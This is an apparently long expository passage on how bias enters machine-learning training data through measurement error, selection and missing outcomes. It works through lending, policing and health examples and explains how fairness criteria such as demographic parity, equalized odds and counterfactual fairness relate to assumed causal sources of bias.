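The arrest record is a collider, because both offending and policing cause it. Among people with the same record, heavier policing goes with less offending. To state the result generally, let Z be the added feature and R the part of Z that the other features do not predict. In a linear model trained on the recorded label Y, adding Z changes each prediction by cR, where c = Cov(R, Y) / Var(R) and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two variables rise and fall together. The average squared error, measured against the true outcome Y*, then changes by

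c²Var(R) − 2c Cov(R, Y*)

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that Z makes predictions worse if it is related to Y but is either unrelated to Y* or related to it in the opposite direction. Under the formula, Z also makes predictions worse when both covariances are positive but its covariance with Y* is less than half its covariance with Y. If the label's errors are unrelated to any feature, the two covariances are equal and the usual advice to add more information holds.

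Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel's 2023 preprint gives the structural equations of a simulated example. Policing and offending each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past and future offending have a covariance of 0.4 apart from any effect of neighbourhood. The researchers vary how strongly neighbourhood affects offending. When that strength is zero, the equations imply that R has a covariance of about 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending. Adding neighbourhood to the model is harmful until its effect on offending reaches roughly 0.38.

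Nobody knows that effect in a real city. The researchers took 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county and trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. They then simulated who would reoffend under a range of assumptions. The model without location ranked people better if people arrested in heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and record, and the model with location did better if they offended sufficiently more. The arrest data can't show which is true, so choosing which columns to include depends on a causal assumption, even though the choice looks purely technical.

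The health data allow a more direct test, because they record illness as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. The data were a synthetic version of the hospital's records, built to preserve patients' privacy, so the exact numbers matter less than the consistent direction of the results.

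### Selection into the data

People can also be missing from the data for reasons connected with their group. If inclusion depends on group and outcome, the graph has the arrows A → S ← Y*, and the selection is described by

P(S = 1 | A = a, Y* = y)

The lender's figures of 80 and 60 percent can arise in this way too. Suppose that 80 of 100 people in each group would repay. The database covers all of group 0, but in group 1 it contains all 20 people who would default and only 30 of the 80 who would repay, perhaps because a rival bank attracts the best customers. The recorded repayment rate in group 1 is then 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. Every label is correct, so correcting labels would not help. The lender could recover the true rate by counting each of the 30 repaying customers 80/30 times, but it would have to know that only 37.5 percent of group 1's reliable customers had entered the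 database, and the database does not contain that percentage.

Bias in which cases enter the data is less damaging when inclusion depends only on group. One example is Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 images of skin conditions from two dermatology atlases. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 86 percent of the images show lighter skin. A model trained on them has fewer examples of dark skin to learn from, but the imbalance does not by itself distort what those examples show about disease.

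Data from police searches can mislead in different ways, depending on how an analyst counts. Loftus and colleagues describe officers who stop one race more often to look for drugs and then use the results to justify the practice. Suppose 10 percent of each group carry drugs, and police search 400 of 1,000 people in the first group and 100 of 1,000 in the second. They will find about 40 carriers in the first group and 10 in the second. The first group then appears four times as likely to carry drugs if the analyst counts carriers found per resident, but the rates per search are equal as long as officers choose at random within each group. If officers search one group on weak suspicion and the other only on strong suspicion, the rate per search is also misleading.

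### Outcomes missing for people who were refused

The last entry point is the decision itself. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, just as a refused applicant cannot default. The label exists only for people who received a favourable decision:

Y = Y* if D = 1, and Y is missing if D = 0

This is harder to handle when past decisions depended on more than the recorded features. A loan officer who meets an applicant may notice something, H, that never reaches the file. The graph is then X → D ← H → Y*, with D → S. Suppose that 100 applicants have identical files. The officer approves 50, of whom 45 repay, and refuses 50, of whom 25 would have repaid. The recorded repayment rate for such files is 90 percent, but the true rate is 70 percent. If a model approves everyone with such a file, 30 percent of them will default, while its builders expect 10 percent.

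*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and proposed a way to compare a model with human judges despite the missing outcomes. The method requires judges who differ in leniency and receive cases more or less at random. If the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 70, analysts take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and remove the 20 that the model rates riskiest. They then compare the failure rate among the remaining 70 with the rate among the 70 whom the stricter judge released. Since the judges received similar cases, a lower rate in the model's group is evidence that the model chose better. The method cannot evaluate a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did.

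Missing outcomes can also make a fairness correction create new unfairness. Suppose that 80 people in each group would repay, half with strong credit files and half with weak ones. The lender used to approve all 80 in group 0, but in group 1 it approved only the 40 with strong files and 10 of those with weak files. It now approves only people with strong files. Because the records show repayment only for people who were approved, this rule seems to favour group 1. The lender corrects it by also approving 24 of the people in group 0 who have weak files but would repay. It then approves 64 of the 80 people who would repay in group 0, but only 40 of the 80 in group 1.

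| True-positive rate | Group 0 | Group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong files only, according to the records | 40 of 80 (50%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Strong files only, among everyone who would repay | 40 of 80 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| After the correction, according to the records | 64 of 80 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| After the correction, among everyone who would repay | 64 of 80 (80%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

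Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that under certain conditions a rule corrected to satisfy equal opportunity in the recorded data still harms the group that the old policy harmed. They find the same pattern in data from New York's stop-and-frisk policing. They also show how to reweight the records to estimate the true rates, but this requires outside data about the whole population.

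### Experiments that add a known bias

Researchers can measure the effect of a bias by adding it to a dataset. Ceccon and colleagues did this with seven well-known datasets, one of which they divided into groups in two ways. They added bias only to the training data. To create underrepresentation, they removed members of the disadvantaged group at random. To create label bias, they changed a share f of that group's positive labels to negative. They also measured how well the other features reveal group membership, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect identification. The table gives the resulting gap in true-positive rates between the groups, averaged over ten runs. The models were neural networks for the two image datasets and logistic regressions for the rest.

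| Data and groups | How well features reveal the group | No added bias | Group removed entirely | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Census income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Local crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Census income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
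| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German loans, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing the whole group from the training data did not produce a larger average gap in any row than changing a fifth of its positive labels. This is probably because random removal leaves the remaining data accurate, while changing labels makes the model learn a false relationship between features and outcome. If features predict the outcome in much the same way in both groups, a model can learn the relationship from one group and apply it to the other.

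How much damage the false labels do depends on whether the other features reveal who belongs to the group. If they do, the model learns to predict bad outcomes for that group in particular; otherwise, its errors are spread across everyone. In the employment data, the true-positive rate fell in both groups, so the gap between them barely changed. Removing the features most closely related to sex from the census data also weakened the effect of the changed labels.

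Ceccon and colleagues go further and conclude that, with a fifth of the labels changed, it may be better for a disadvantaged group to be absent from the training data altogether. Their evidence is thin, because leaving the group out reduced the average gap in six of the eight comparisons, but the reduction was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status. The two biases are also hard to compare, since a share of missing people and a share of wrong labels have no common unit. People rarely go missing at random, either. Baumann's program can instead remove the members of group 1 with the highest values of the latent trait, which distorts the data much as the rival bank did.

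Some simulations introduce bias in the social process that generates the data, rather than in the finished dataset. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated loan applications by individuals from two groups, with adjustable biases, and trained classifiers on the resulting records.

These experiments can show the effects of a given bias, because the researchers know what they altered, but they cannot show that a real dataset contains that bias. The test data that Ceccon and colleagues call unbiased are random samples of the original datasets, and in the COMPAS data the original label still records whether someone was arrested again. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding errors to any that were already there, and the old and new errors might add up or partly cancel out. The same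 researchers propose a "data bias profile", a set of measurements that responds to each kind of added bias without needing clean data. They concede that it may be impossible to distinguish a biased dataset from an accurate one in which the groups really differ.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) met the same limit in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, using images in which annotators had outlined an object. In a collection of 30,000 faces, they shrank the outlines on a chosen share of the women's pictures, so they knew which labels were wrong and could check whether their method found them. They had no verified outlines for a collection of real skin lesions, and they state that label error is not the only possible explanation for differences between skin tones. Their correction makes the model outline every image in the style of a reference group, so someone must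 first decide which group has the better labels. An automatic version picks the group that the model fits more easily early in training, but that group's images may simply be easier to outline.

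## Which fairness criterion fits which assumed source of bias

A lender that blames its clerks for the gap in its repayment records still has to decide which fairness criterion its next model should meet. Several researchers have proved results that link an assumed source of bias to a criterion. Some of these results seem to contradict one another, largely because they rest on different assumptions about the errors in the records and about what a good rule should achieve.

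### Two worldviews

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a decision using three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge, such as a college applicant's grit. The observed space contains the available records, such as her answers to a survey about grit. The decision space contains the results, such as admission or rejection. The latent trait W and the true outcome Y* belong to the construct space, X and Y to the observed space, and D to the decision space.

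Nobody can observe the construct space, so calling a decision fair requires an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues call such an assumption a worldview and formalise two. "What you see is what you get" means the records preserve the real differences between people, apart from a small error, so applicants with similar grades and test scores have similar ability. "We're all equal" means the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities in the construct space, so any large gap in the records must have arisen when someone measured or recorded those qualities.

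If the records are accurate, a college that treats similar records alike also treats similar applicants alike, which is what Friedler and colleagues mean by fairness. Forcing equal results on the groups would then be unfair, because the college would turn down some applicants in favour of others with less ability. Even with accurate records, though, a yes-or-no decision cannot treat all similar applicants alike, because any cut-off separates applicants who are almost identical. If the groups are really equal but the records are biased, giving each group the same spread of decisions avoids discrimination, while treating similar records alike carries the bias into the decisions.

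Both worldviews are true if the groups are equal and their records are accurate, and both are false if the records exaggerate a real gap. Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to be a policy instead of a belief. A college may accept that applicants from poor neighbourhoods are less well prepared, attribute this to schools they did not choose, and decide to treat the groups as equal anyway. The mathematics is the same in either case, but evidence that the groups are unequally prepared could refute only the belief.

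### Which criterion each worldview supports

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, reduce the worldviews to short statements about the outcome that a model predicts:

We're all equal: Y* is independent of A

What you see is what you get: Y = Y*

They then define *disparity amplification*, which occurs when decisions differ between groups by more than the true outcomes do. For yes-or-no decisions, this means

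|P(D = 1 | A = 0) − P(D = 1 | A = 1)| > |P(Y* = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y* = 1 | A = 1)|

A worldview supports a fairness criterion if, under that worldview, a perfectly accurate model would meet the criterion and every model that meets it avoids amplification.

Demographic parity always prevents amplification, because it leaves no gap between the groups in the decisions. But a perfectly accurate model meets it only if the groups are equal. If the lender's repayment rates of 80 and 60 percent are real, a model with equal approval rates can be right about at most 90 percent of people, averaged over the two groups. It could reach 90 percent by approving everyone who would repay and another 20 percent of group 1 who would default. Demographic parity therefore fits the assumption that "we're all equal".

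Equalized odds belongs with accurate records. If TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates that both groups share, the approval rate in group a is

P(D = 1 | A = a) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × P(Y* = 1 | A = a)

The gap in approvals is therefore the gap in repayment multiplied by the difference between TPR and FPR, which cannot exceed 1. With rates of 0.9 and 0.4, the lender would approve 80 percent of group 0 and 70 percent of group 1, half the gap in repayment. If the records are wrong, the gap in approvals can exceed the gap in repayment. The model that reproduced the harsh clerks' labels met equalized odds perfectly on those labels but had a 20-point gap in approvals, although the groups repaid equally often.

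Calibration does not prevent amplification under either worldview. Suppose the lender approves 99 percent of group 0 and 1 percent of group 1, and that in both groups about 80.2 percent of the approved and 59.8 percent of the refused would repay. The decisions are calibrated, and about 80 percent of group 0 and 60 percent of group 1 would repay overall. The 20-point gap in repayment becomes a 98-point gap in approvals. Hedden argued that fairness might require calibration, not that calibration limits the gap between groups, so this example does not refute him.

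Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that avoiding amplification is not enough for fairness either. If half of each group would repay a loan, a lender could approve exactly those in group 0 who would repay and exactly those in group 1 who would not. Approval rates would be equal, but every decision in group 1 would be wrong.

They doubt that either worldview is often true and propose a family of positions in between, each defined by α, the fraction (from 0 to 1) of the gap in the records that reflects a gap in true outcomes. If two groups' true repayment rates are 80 and 70 percent and the records show 80 and 60, α is one half, and the approval rates should differ by at most 10 points. This allows people to disagree by degrees, but neither α nor Y* is in the database.

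### From a causal graph to a criterion

The worldviews are assumptions about whether the records are biased, not how. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) start instead from the causal graph and ask which statistical criterion coincides with counterfactual fairness, which nobody can observe directly.

The features divide into a part that group membership (A) does not affect, Xᵤ, and a part that it does, Xₐ. A counterfactually fair model can use only Xᵤ, because Xₐ would have been different had the person belonged to another group. Which fairness criterion fits then depends on how A and Xᵤ are connected in the data.

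Take a hospital that trains a model to predict a disease, Y, from patients who have laboratory results on file. Sick people are more likely to have had tests, and so are wealthy people. With A as social class, the graph is

Xᵤ → Y → S ← A → Xₐ

The selection indicator S is a collider, and the hospital conditions on it by using only patients with S = 1, which creates an association between disease and class. Wealthy people get tests even when healthy, so among patients with results on file, the poorer ones are more often sick. Since Xᵤ is related to disease, it is also related to class in this sample. A model based on Xᵤ will therefore flag poor patients at a higher rate and fail demographic parity.

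Among sick patients, Xᵤ is unrelated to class, because the path from Xᵤ to A runs through Y and holding Y fixed blocks it. The same is true among healthy patients. A model that uses only Xᵤ therefore has equal true-positive and false-positive rates across classes, which is equalized odds. A model that also uses Xₐ is linked to class by a direct path that holding Y fixed does not block, so it fails equalized odds unless the effects happen to cancel. Barring such cancellation, a model in this graph is counterfactually fair if and only if it meets equalized odds.

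With measurement error, the graph is Xᵤ → Y* → Y ← A. Anthis and Veitch give the example of race affecting whether the police report a crime but not whether someone commits it. The recorded label Y is the collider here, but cases are not selected by it, so Xᵤ and A remain independent and the matching criterion is demographic parity. Equalized odds conditions on Y, which would create an association between Xᵤ and A. With selection on predictors, the graph is Y ← Xᵤ → S ← A. An example is a bank whose customers choose it partly because of their finances. The group A and the outcome Y are independent given Xᵤ, and the matching criterion is calibration.

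Anthis and Veitch tested this on American census data, after adding an artificial group attribute and then each kind of bias. The table shows how much the groups differ on each criterion for a counterfactually fair model.

| Added bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error | −0.001 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| Selection on the label | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
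| Selection on predictors | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each row, only the predicted criterion is close to zero. Another of their theorems is that the best counterfactually fair model is also the most accurate model for the population without selection, provided that selection is on predictors, or on the label with the overall outcome rate unchanged. In the test with selection on the label, the fair model predicted 86.6 percent of unbiased cases correctly, against 85.7 percent for an ordinary model. No such guarantee exists for measurement error, because the training data do not contain the true labels. In that test, the fair model reached 82.0 percent and the ordinary one 80.3 percent, while a model trained on correct labels reached 86.7 percent.

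The results depend on three assumptions: nothing in the model causes group membership, nothing causes both group membership and another variable, and the association between group and label is "purely spurious". The third means that, among people in the same group, Xᵤ contains everything that the features reveal about the label. It excludes the case where worse schools or wages lower one group's ability to repay, since group membership then affects the outcome through the features that predict it. The measurement-error graph has no arrow from A to Y*, which amounts to assuming "we're all equal", and it leads to the same criterion as Yeom and Tschantz's analysis.

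The remaining assumption, called faithfulness, is that no effects exactly cancel. Training a model to meet a criterion may create such a cancellation, as when the lender reaches equal approval rates by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Meeting the matching criterion is therefore weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness when the builder has aimed for it.

The match with calibration is secure for a score that equals the outcome rate at each value of Xᵤ, but less so for a decision based on a cut-off. Group and outcome are independent when Xᵤ is held fixed, but a yes-or-no decision puts people with different values of Xᵤ together. This is why precision differed between the rooms in Hedden's coin example, although the predictor ignored the rooms.

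### Learning a good rule from biased records

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) focuses on accuracy. It examines whether a lender that trains a model on biased records, but requires the model to meet a fairness criterion in those records, will learn the same rule it would have learned from unbiased ones.

In this model, each group has a best possible rule, which approves the same share of people in both groups. Outcomes are partly unpredictable, so the true outcome differs from the rule's prediction with probability η, which is also the same in both groups. Bias affects only group 1's data, in one or both of two ways. Some people may drop out of the data, leaving a share k₁ of those who would repay and a share k₀ of those who would default. Clerks may also wrongly record a share f of the remaining repayments as defaults.

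Suppose 540 people in group 0 and 180 in group 1 apply for loans. Half of each group have strong files, and the best rule approves exactly those people. With η = 1/3, two thirds of applicants with strong files repay, and one third of those with weak files do. What counts as a strong file may differ between the groups; if it did not, the lender could learn the rule from group 0 alone. The database records only a third of group 1's repayments (k₁ = 1/3) but all of its defaults.

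| | Repaid | Defaulted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0, strong file | 180 | 90 |
| Group 0, weak file | 90 | 180 |
| Group 1, strong file, in reality | 60 | 30 |
| Group 1, weak file, in reality | 30 | 60 |
| Group 1, strong file, in the database | 20 | 30 |
| Group 1, weak file, in the database | 10 | 60 |

Of the 90 people in group 1 with strong files, the database contains 20 who repaid and 30 who defaulted. Defaults now outnumber repayments even among the strong files, so a model trained to minimise errors in the database will refuse everyone in group 1 while approving strong files in group 0. This produces 180 + 30 = 210 errors in the database, whereas the best rule makes 180 + 40 = 220.

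Equal opportunity prevents this. Refusing all of group 1 gives that group a true-positive rate of zero, so the lender would also have to refuse everyone in group 0 who repaid. Refusing everybody produces 270 + 30 = 300 errors and approving everybody produces 360, while the best rule produces 220. The best rule also meets equal opportunity in the database, because the missing repayments are missing at random. Its true-positive rate is two thirds in both groups, with 180 out of 270 in group 0 and 20 out of 30 in group 1.

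The general proof follows the same steps. Blum and Stangl first show that if a rule wrongly refuses some strong files and wrongly approves some weak ones, the lender can correct both mistakes together, keep the true-positive rate unchanged and reduce the errors. Only rules that err in one direction remain. For these, the number of errors rises or falls in a straight line as the rule moves away from the best one, so the winner must be the best rule, refusing everybody or approving everybody. If r is group 1's share of the population, the best rule wins when

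(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)k₁(1 − 2f) − ηk₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)k₀ − ηk₁(1 − 2f)] > 0

The upper condition requires recorded repayments to outnumber recorded defaults among strong files across both groups. In the example, group 0 has a surplus of 90 repayments and group 1 a deficit of 10, so the condition holds easily. The lower condition requires defaults to outnumber repayments among weak files. Both conditions hold if group 1 is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, whatever the amount of bias, short of removing or mislabelling every case. The method works because the reliable records of a large group outweigh the unreliable records of a small one.

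Other constraints recover the best rule less often. Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting, which gives extra weight to group 1's recorded repayments so that repayments make up the same share of each group's records.

| Constraint or correction | Repayments missing from group 1 | Repayments in group 1 marked as defaults | Both, and defaults may be missing too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions |
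| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No, but see below | No |

Equalized odds fails with false labels for the same reason that the perfect model failed the audit of the faulty records. If clerks mark a third of group 1's repayments as defaults and nobody is missing from the data, the best rule has a recorded false-positive rate of 42 percent in group 1 (50 of 120) and 33 percent in group 0. Equalized odds requires these rates to be equal, so it excludes the best rule.

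Reweighting can miss a bias that leaves a group's repayment rate unchanged. Suppose 30 people in a group of 120 would repay, and a perfect rule could identify them. If two thirds of the defaulters are missing from the database and clerks record half of the repayments as defaults, the database holds 60 people, 15 of them marked as having repaid. The repayment rate is still a quarter, so there is nothing to reweight. But half of the 30 people who would repay are now recorded as defaulters, so the correct rule fits the data no better than refusing the whole group.

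The entries for demographic parity depend on which people the lender counts. In the database with missing repayments, the best rule approves 50 percent of group 0 but 50 of the 120 people in group 1, or 42 percent, so it fails demographic parity. But it approves half of all applicants in each group when those missing from the database are included. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, measure parity in this original population and prove that demographic parity can then also recover the best rule, under its own conditions. Where the only problem is false labels, nobody is missing, so the two ways of counting agree. The best rule then meets demographic parity, and Sharma and Deshpande's condition simplifies to the one for equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl's "no" therefore seems mistaken in that case.

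Sharma and Deshpande also explain more simply why recovery is possible. The bias changes each applicant's apparent chance of repaying but keeps the order within a group. In the example, the apparent chance for applicants in group 1 falls from 2/3 to 2/5 if they have strong files, and from 1/3 to 1/7 if they have weak ones. A model that approves anyone above one half now refuses both. Any cut-off between 1/7 and 2/5 would separate them correctly, and the fairness constraint pushes the cut-off for group 1 into that range. Sharma and Deshpande extend the result to cases where some outcomes are easier to predict than others, and to models that may leave doubtful cases undecided. Each version still assumes that the rule to be recovered would meet equal opportunity in unbiased data.

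### Why the advice for biased labels differs

For biased labels, Anthis and Veitch's graph leads to demographic parity, while Blum and Stangl recommend equal opportunity. Part of the disagreement comes from the direction of the errors. Blum and Stangl's clerks make only one kind of mistake: they mark some repayments in group 1 as defaults. Everyone still marked as repaid really did repay, so the recorded true-positive rate is correct. With these errors, the best rule in the example meets both criteria.

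Suppose instead that the clerks favour group 0 and mark a third of its defaults as repaid. Group 0 then has 210 recorded repayments among strong files and 150 among weak ones. The best rule's recorded true-positive rate is now 58 percent in group 0 (210 of 360) and still 67 percent in group 1, so equal opportunity excludes it. Demographic parity still allows the best rule because it doesn't use the labels. This may partly explain why equal opportunity failed in Baumann's simulation, where lenient staff made men's repayment look better than it was. In a causal graph, an arrow from A to Y covers both kinds of mistake, because it shows that the group affects the label but not in which direction the errors go. Anyone relying on equal opportunity also needs to know that direction.

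The aims also differ. Blum and Stangl want the most accurate rule, which may differ between groups. That rule can refuse an applicant it might have approved with the same file in the other group, so a lender can recover the most accurate rule and still violate counterfactual fairness.

### Equal base rates are an assumption

Both sets of results assume that the groups would have equal outcome rates if the records were unbiased, at least where labels are wrong. Blum and Stangl state this assumption and concede that it may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to offences that groups commit at similar rates and for which police arrest them at very different rates.

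The lender cannot confirm this from the records. If nobody is missing from the database with 120 people from group 1, only 20 of the 50 people with strong files really repaid. Refusing the whole group is then the most accurate rule, and equal opportunity makes the lender approve 50 people, of whom 30 default. The total number of errors rises from 210 to 220, and this time the errors are real. One may still think a lender should not refuse a whole group, but accuracy would no longer be the reason.

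If true repayment rates differ between groups, the best rule can fail equal opportunity even when the data are perfect. If only a quarter of the 180 people in group 1 had strong files, 30 people with strong files and 45 with weak ones would repay. The best rule's true-positive rate would then be 40 percent in group 1, against 67 percent in group 0. Reweighting has the same weakness as the equal opportunity criterion, since it treats any difference in repayment rates as an error to remove.

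Blum and Stangl's proof assumes unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) measured how much this assumption matters. Their program adds a chosen bias to training data, applies a fairness method and compares the resulting model with the best rule for the unbiased data. They recreated Blum and Stangl's setting with three features, a minority of 20 percent and η = 0.4, removed some of the minority's positive cases, and imposed equalized odds. With 300 training cases, the model agreed with the best rule on 84 percent of test cases on average, with 3,000 on 94 percent and with 30,000 on 98 percent. With 3,000 cases, an unconstrained model did better if no more than a fifth of the minority's positive cases were missing. A small lender with mildly biased records might therefore do better without the constraint.

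Unequal base rates did more damage than a shortage of data. Akpinar and colleagues varied the share of the majority that the best rule approves, using 30,000 training cases with 40 percent of the minority's positive cases missing. When the best rule approved 80 percent of the majority and 50 percent of the minority, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42 percent of minority cases, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The constraint also failed when the two groups' labels had different error rates. This does not contradict Blum and Stangl, who had proved that equalized odds cannot handle false labels and had recommended equal opportunity for them.

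### What the records can rule out

The records rarely identify the source of bias, but they sometimes exclude one. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) assume that a single bias has distorted data from a fair world, and work out which datasets could result. In one version of the fair world, the groups have equal rates of good outcomes. In the other, people with the same features have the same chance of a good outcome, whatever their group. Favier and colleagues call the second version "We're All Equal", but it allows the groups to differ overall and is not the worldview that Friedler and colleagues gave that name.

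One of their invented datasets lists how many men and women with each degree received a positive label:

| Degree | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

This argument assumes that label errors depend only on a person's sex and true label, that most labels are correct, and that these counts reflect the true proportions. If recorders had changed some men's positive labels to negative, some men with doctorates would have negative labels, and if they had changed negative labels to positive, some men with bachelor's degrees would have positive ones. The data contain no such men, so the men's labels are correct and their true rate is 45 out of 63, or 71 percent. Among women with doctorates, two thirds have positive labels, so recorders marked at most a third of the women's true positives as negative.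 Under these assumptions, the women's true rate is at most 15 out of 37, or 41 percent, so label bias cannot have produced these data from a world where men and women have equal true rates.

Label bias could have produced these rates from a world in which men and women with the same degree have the same chances. At every degree level, the women's rate is two thirds of the men's, as it would be if recorders had changed a third of the women's positive labels to negative. Someone who attributes the gap to label bias can therefore hold this view of the fair world, but not the other.

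This kind of test is weaker against selection bias. Favier and colleagues prove that if selection depends only on group and outcome, some pattern of selection can always reconcile the data with equal true rates. In the lender's data, the repayment rate is 80 percent in group 0 and 60 percent in group 1. If the rival bank attracted group 1's best customers, the true rate could be 80 percent in both groups. The true rate could also be 60 percent in both, if reliable customers in group 0 were about 2.7 times as likely as defaulters to enter the database and selection in group 1 was even. No set of repayment records, however large, could therefore refute the claim that the groups are equal and that selection explains the gap.

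## Dividing a disparity into causal paths

Several biases often contribute to the same gap between groups, and people may object to one of them while accepting another. With a causal graph, an analyst can identify the paths that produce the gap and estimate how much each contributes. Which contributions are unfair is a separate, moral question.

### A three-point gap

Imagine that a lender scores every applicant, and that group 1 averages 3 points less than group 0. Worse conditions lower the latent trait W by 2 points in group 1, and the scoring method takes off a further point:

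W = U − 2A

X = W − A + E

Here X is the score, U covers everything else that affects creditworthiness, and E is random measurement error. The lender approves scores of 9 or more. An applicant from group 1 scores 7, and whether she should be approved depends on which part of the gap one objects to.

| Objection | Correction | Her score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 7 | Refuse |
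| Measurement error only | +1 | 8 | Refuse |
| Measurement error and unequal conditions | +3 | 10 | Approve |

People who hold these three views can agree on both equations and still disagree about the loan.

They may also disagree about the equations, and the lender's data cannot settle that because they contain A and X but not W. If we replace the 2 with any number b and the 1 with 3 − b, the score is still X = U + E − 3A. If b is 0, the whole gap is measurement error, and someone who objects only to measurement error should add 3 points to group 1's scores. If b is 3, she should add nothing. If b is 5, the scoring favours group 1 by 2 points, and she should subtract 2. Data on more applicants would not help, because every value of b implies the same distribution of scores in each group. As with the admission test, later outcomes could settle the matter only if they were trustworthy. A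 2-point gap in the label could mean that b = 2 and the label is accurate, or that b = 1 and the label understates group 1 by a point.

Someone who objects to both parts needs only the total. As long as nothing else causes both group and score, that total of 3 is the difference between the groups' average scores.

### Counterfactual fairness and permissible paths

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the objection to both parts into a formal criterion. For a person with features x and group a, it requires

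P(D₀ = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D₁ = 1 | X = x, A = a)

where D₀ and D₁ are the decisions she would receive with her group set to 0 and to 1. The calculation takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. *Abduction* infers the noise terms from what is known about her. A score of 7 in group 1 means that U + E = 10.
2. *Action* replaces the equation for A with A = 0.
3. *Prediction* recalculates everything that depends on A. Her score becomes 10.

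The lender refuses her when X is 7 but would approve her if X were 10, so its rule violates the criterion. Approving applicants whenever X + 3A is at least 9 satisfies it, because X + 3A equals U + E, which would be the same whichever group an applicant belonged to. When the record does not determine the noise exactly, abduction gives a probability distribution over its possible values.

Removing the protected attribute A from the inputs does not make a decision counterfactually fair, and can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than others. An insurer who uses car colour alone overcharges members of that race. With race as an additional input, an ordinary linear regression can separate the two reasons for buying a red car,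 and its predictions are counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues also tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance test scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex affected all three, so they could not use any recorded feature directly. One model inferred a hidden quality, "knowledge", from the scores and earlier grades. Another used only the part of the scores and earlier grades that race and sex did not predict. Their typical prediction errors were 0.929 and 0.918, respectively, compared with 0.873 for a model with every input and 0.894 for one without race and sex. These figures are of little use for judging how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fair, because they measure error against a first-year grade that the researchers themselves considered biased.

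Counterfactual fairness treats the whole effect of group membership as unfair, which many people find too strict. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) lets the analyst label some variables "resolving", meaning that group membership may acceptably influence a decision through them. Discrimination remains if some path from A to the decision avoids every resolving variable. *Path-specific* counterfactual fairness applies the same idea to individuals. The analyst changes A along the unfair paths and leaves its influence along the other paths as it was. If W is resolving, the applicant keeps her actual creditworthiness and the change in A acts only through the arrow from A to X, so her score becomes 8 and she is still refused.

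This version needs the split between 2 and 1, so it depends more on the causal model than the strict version does. It also requires someone to say which paths are acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues consider it an advantage of causal language that it can make such value judgments more explicit.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

An auditor usually wants to explain a gap in decisions across a whole population. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, show how to split such a gap exactly, whatever form the equations take. Their graph contains the group A, the decision D, the mediators M between them (such as income), and the common causes C, which are related to both A and D but are not effects of A.

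Let D₀(M₁) be the decision a person would receive if the lender treated her as a member of group 0 while her mediators stayed as they would be in group 1. Two hypothetical approval rates then fit between the two actual ones:

| Approval rate | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| P(D₀ = 1 given A = 0) | Group 0 as it is |
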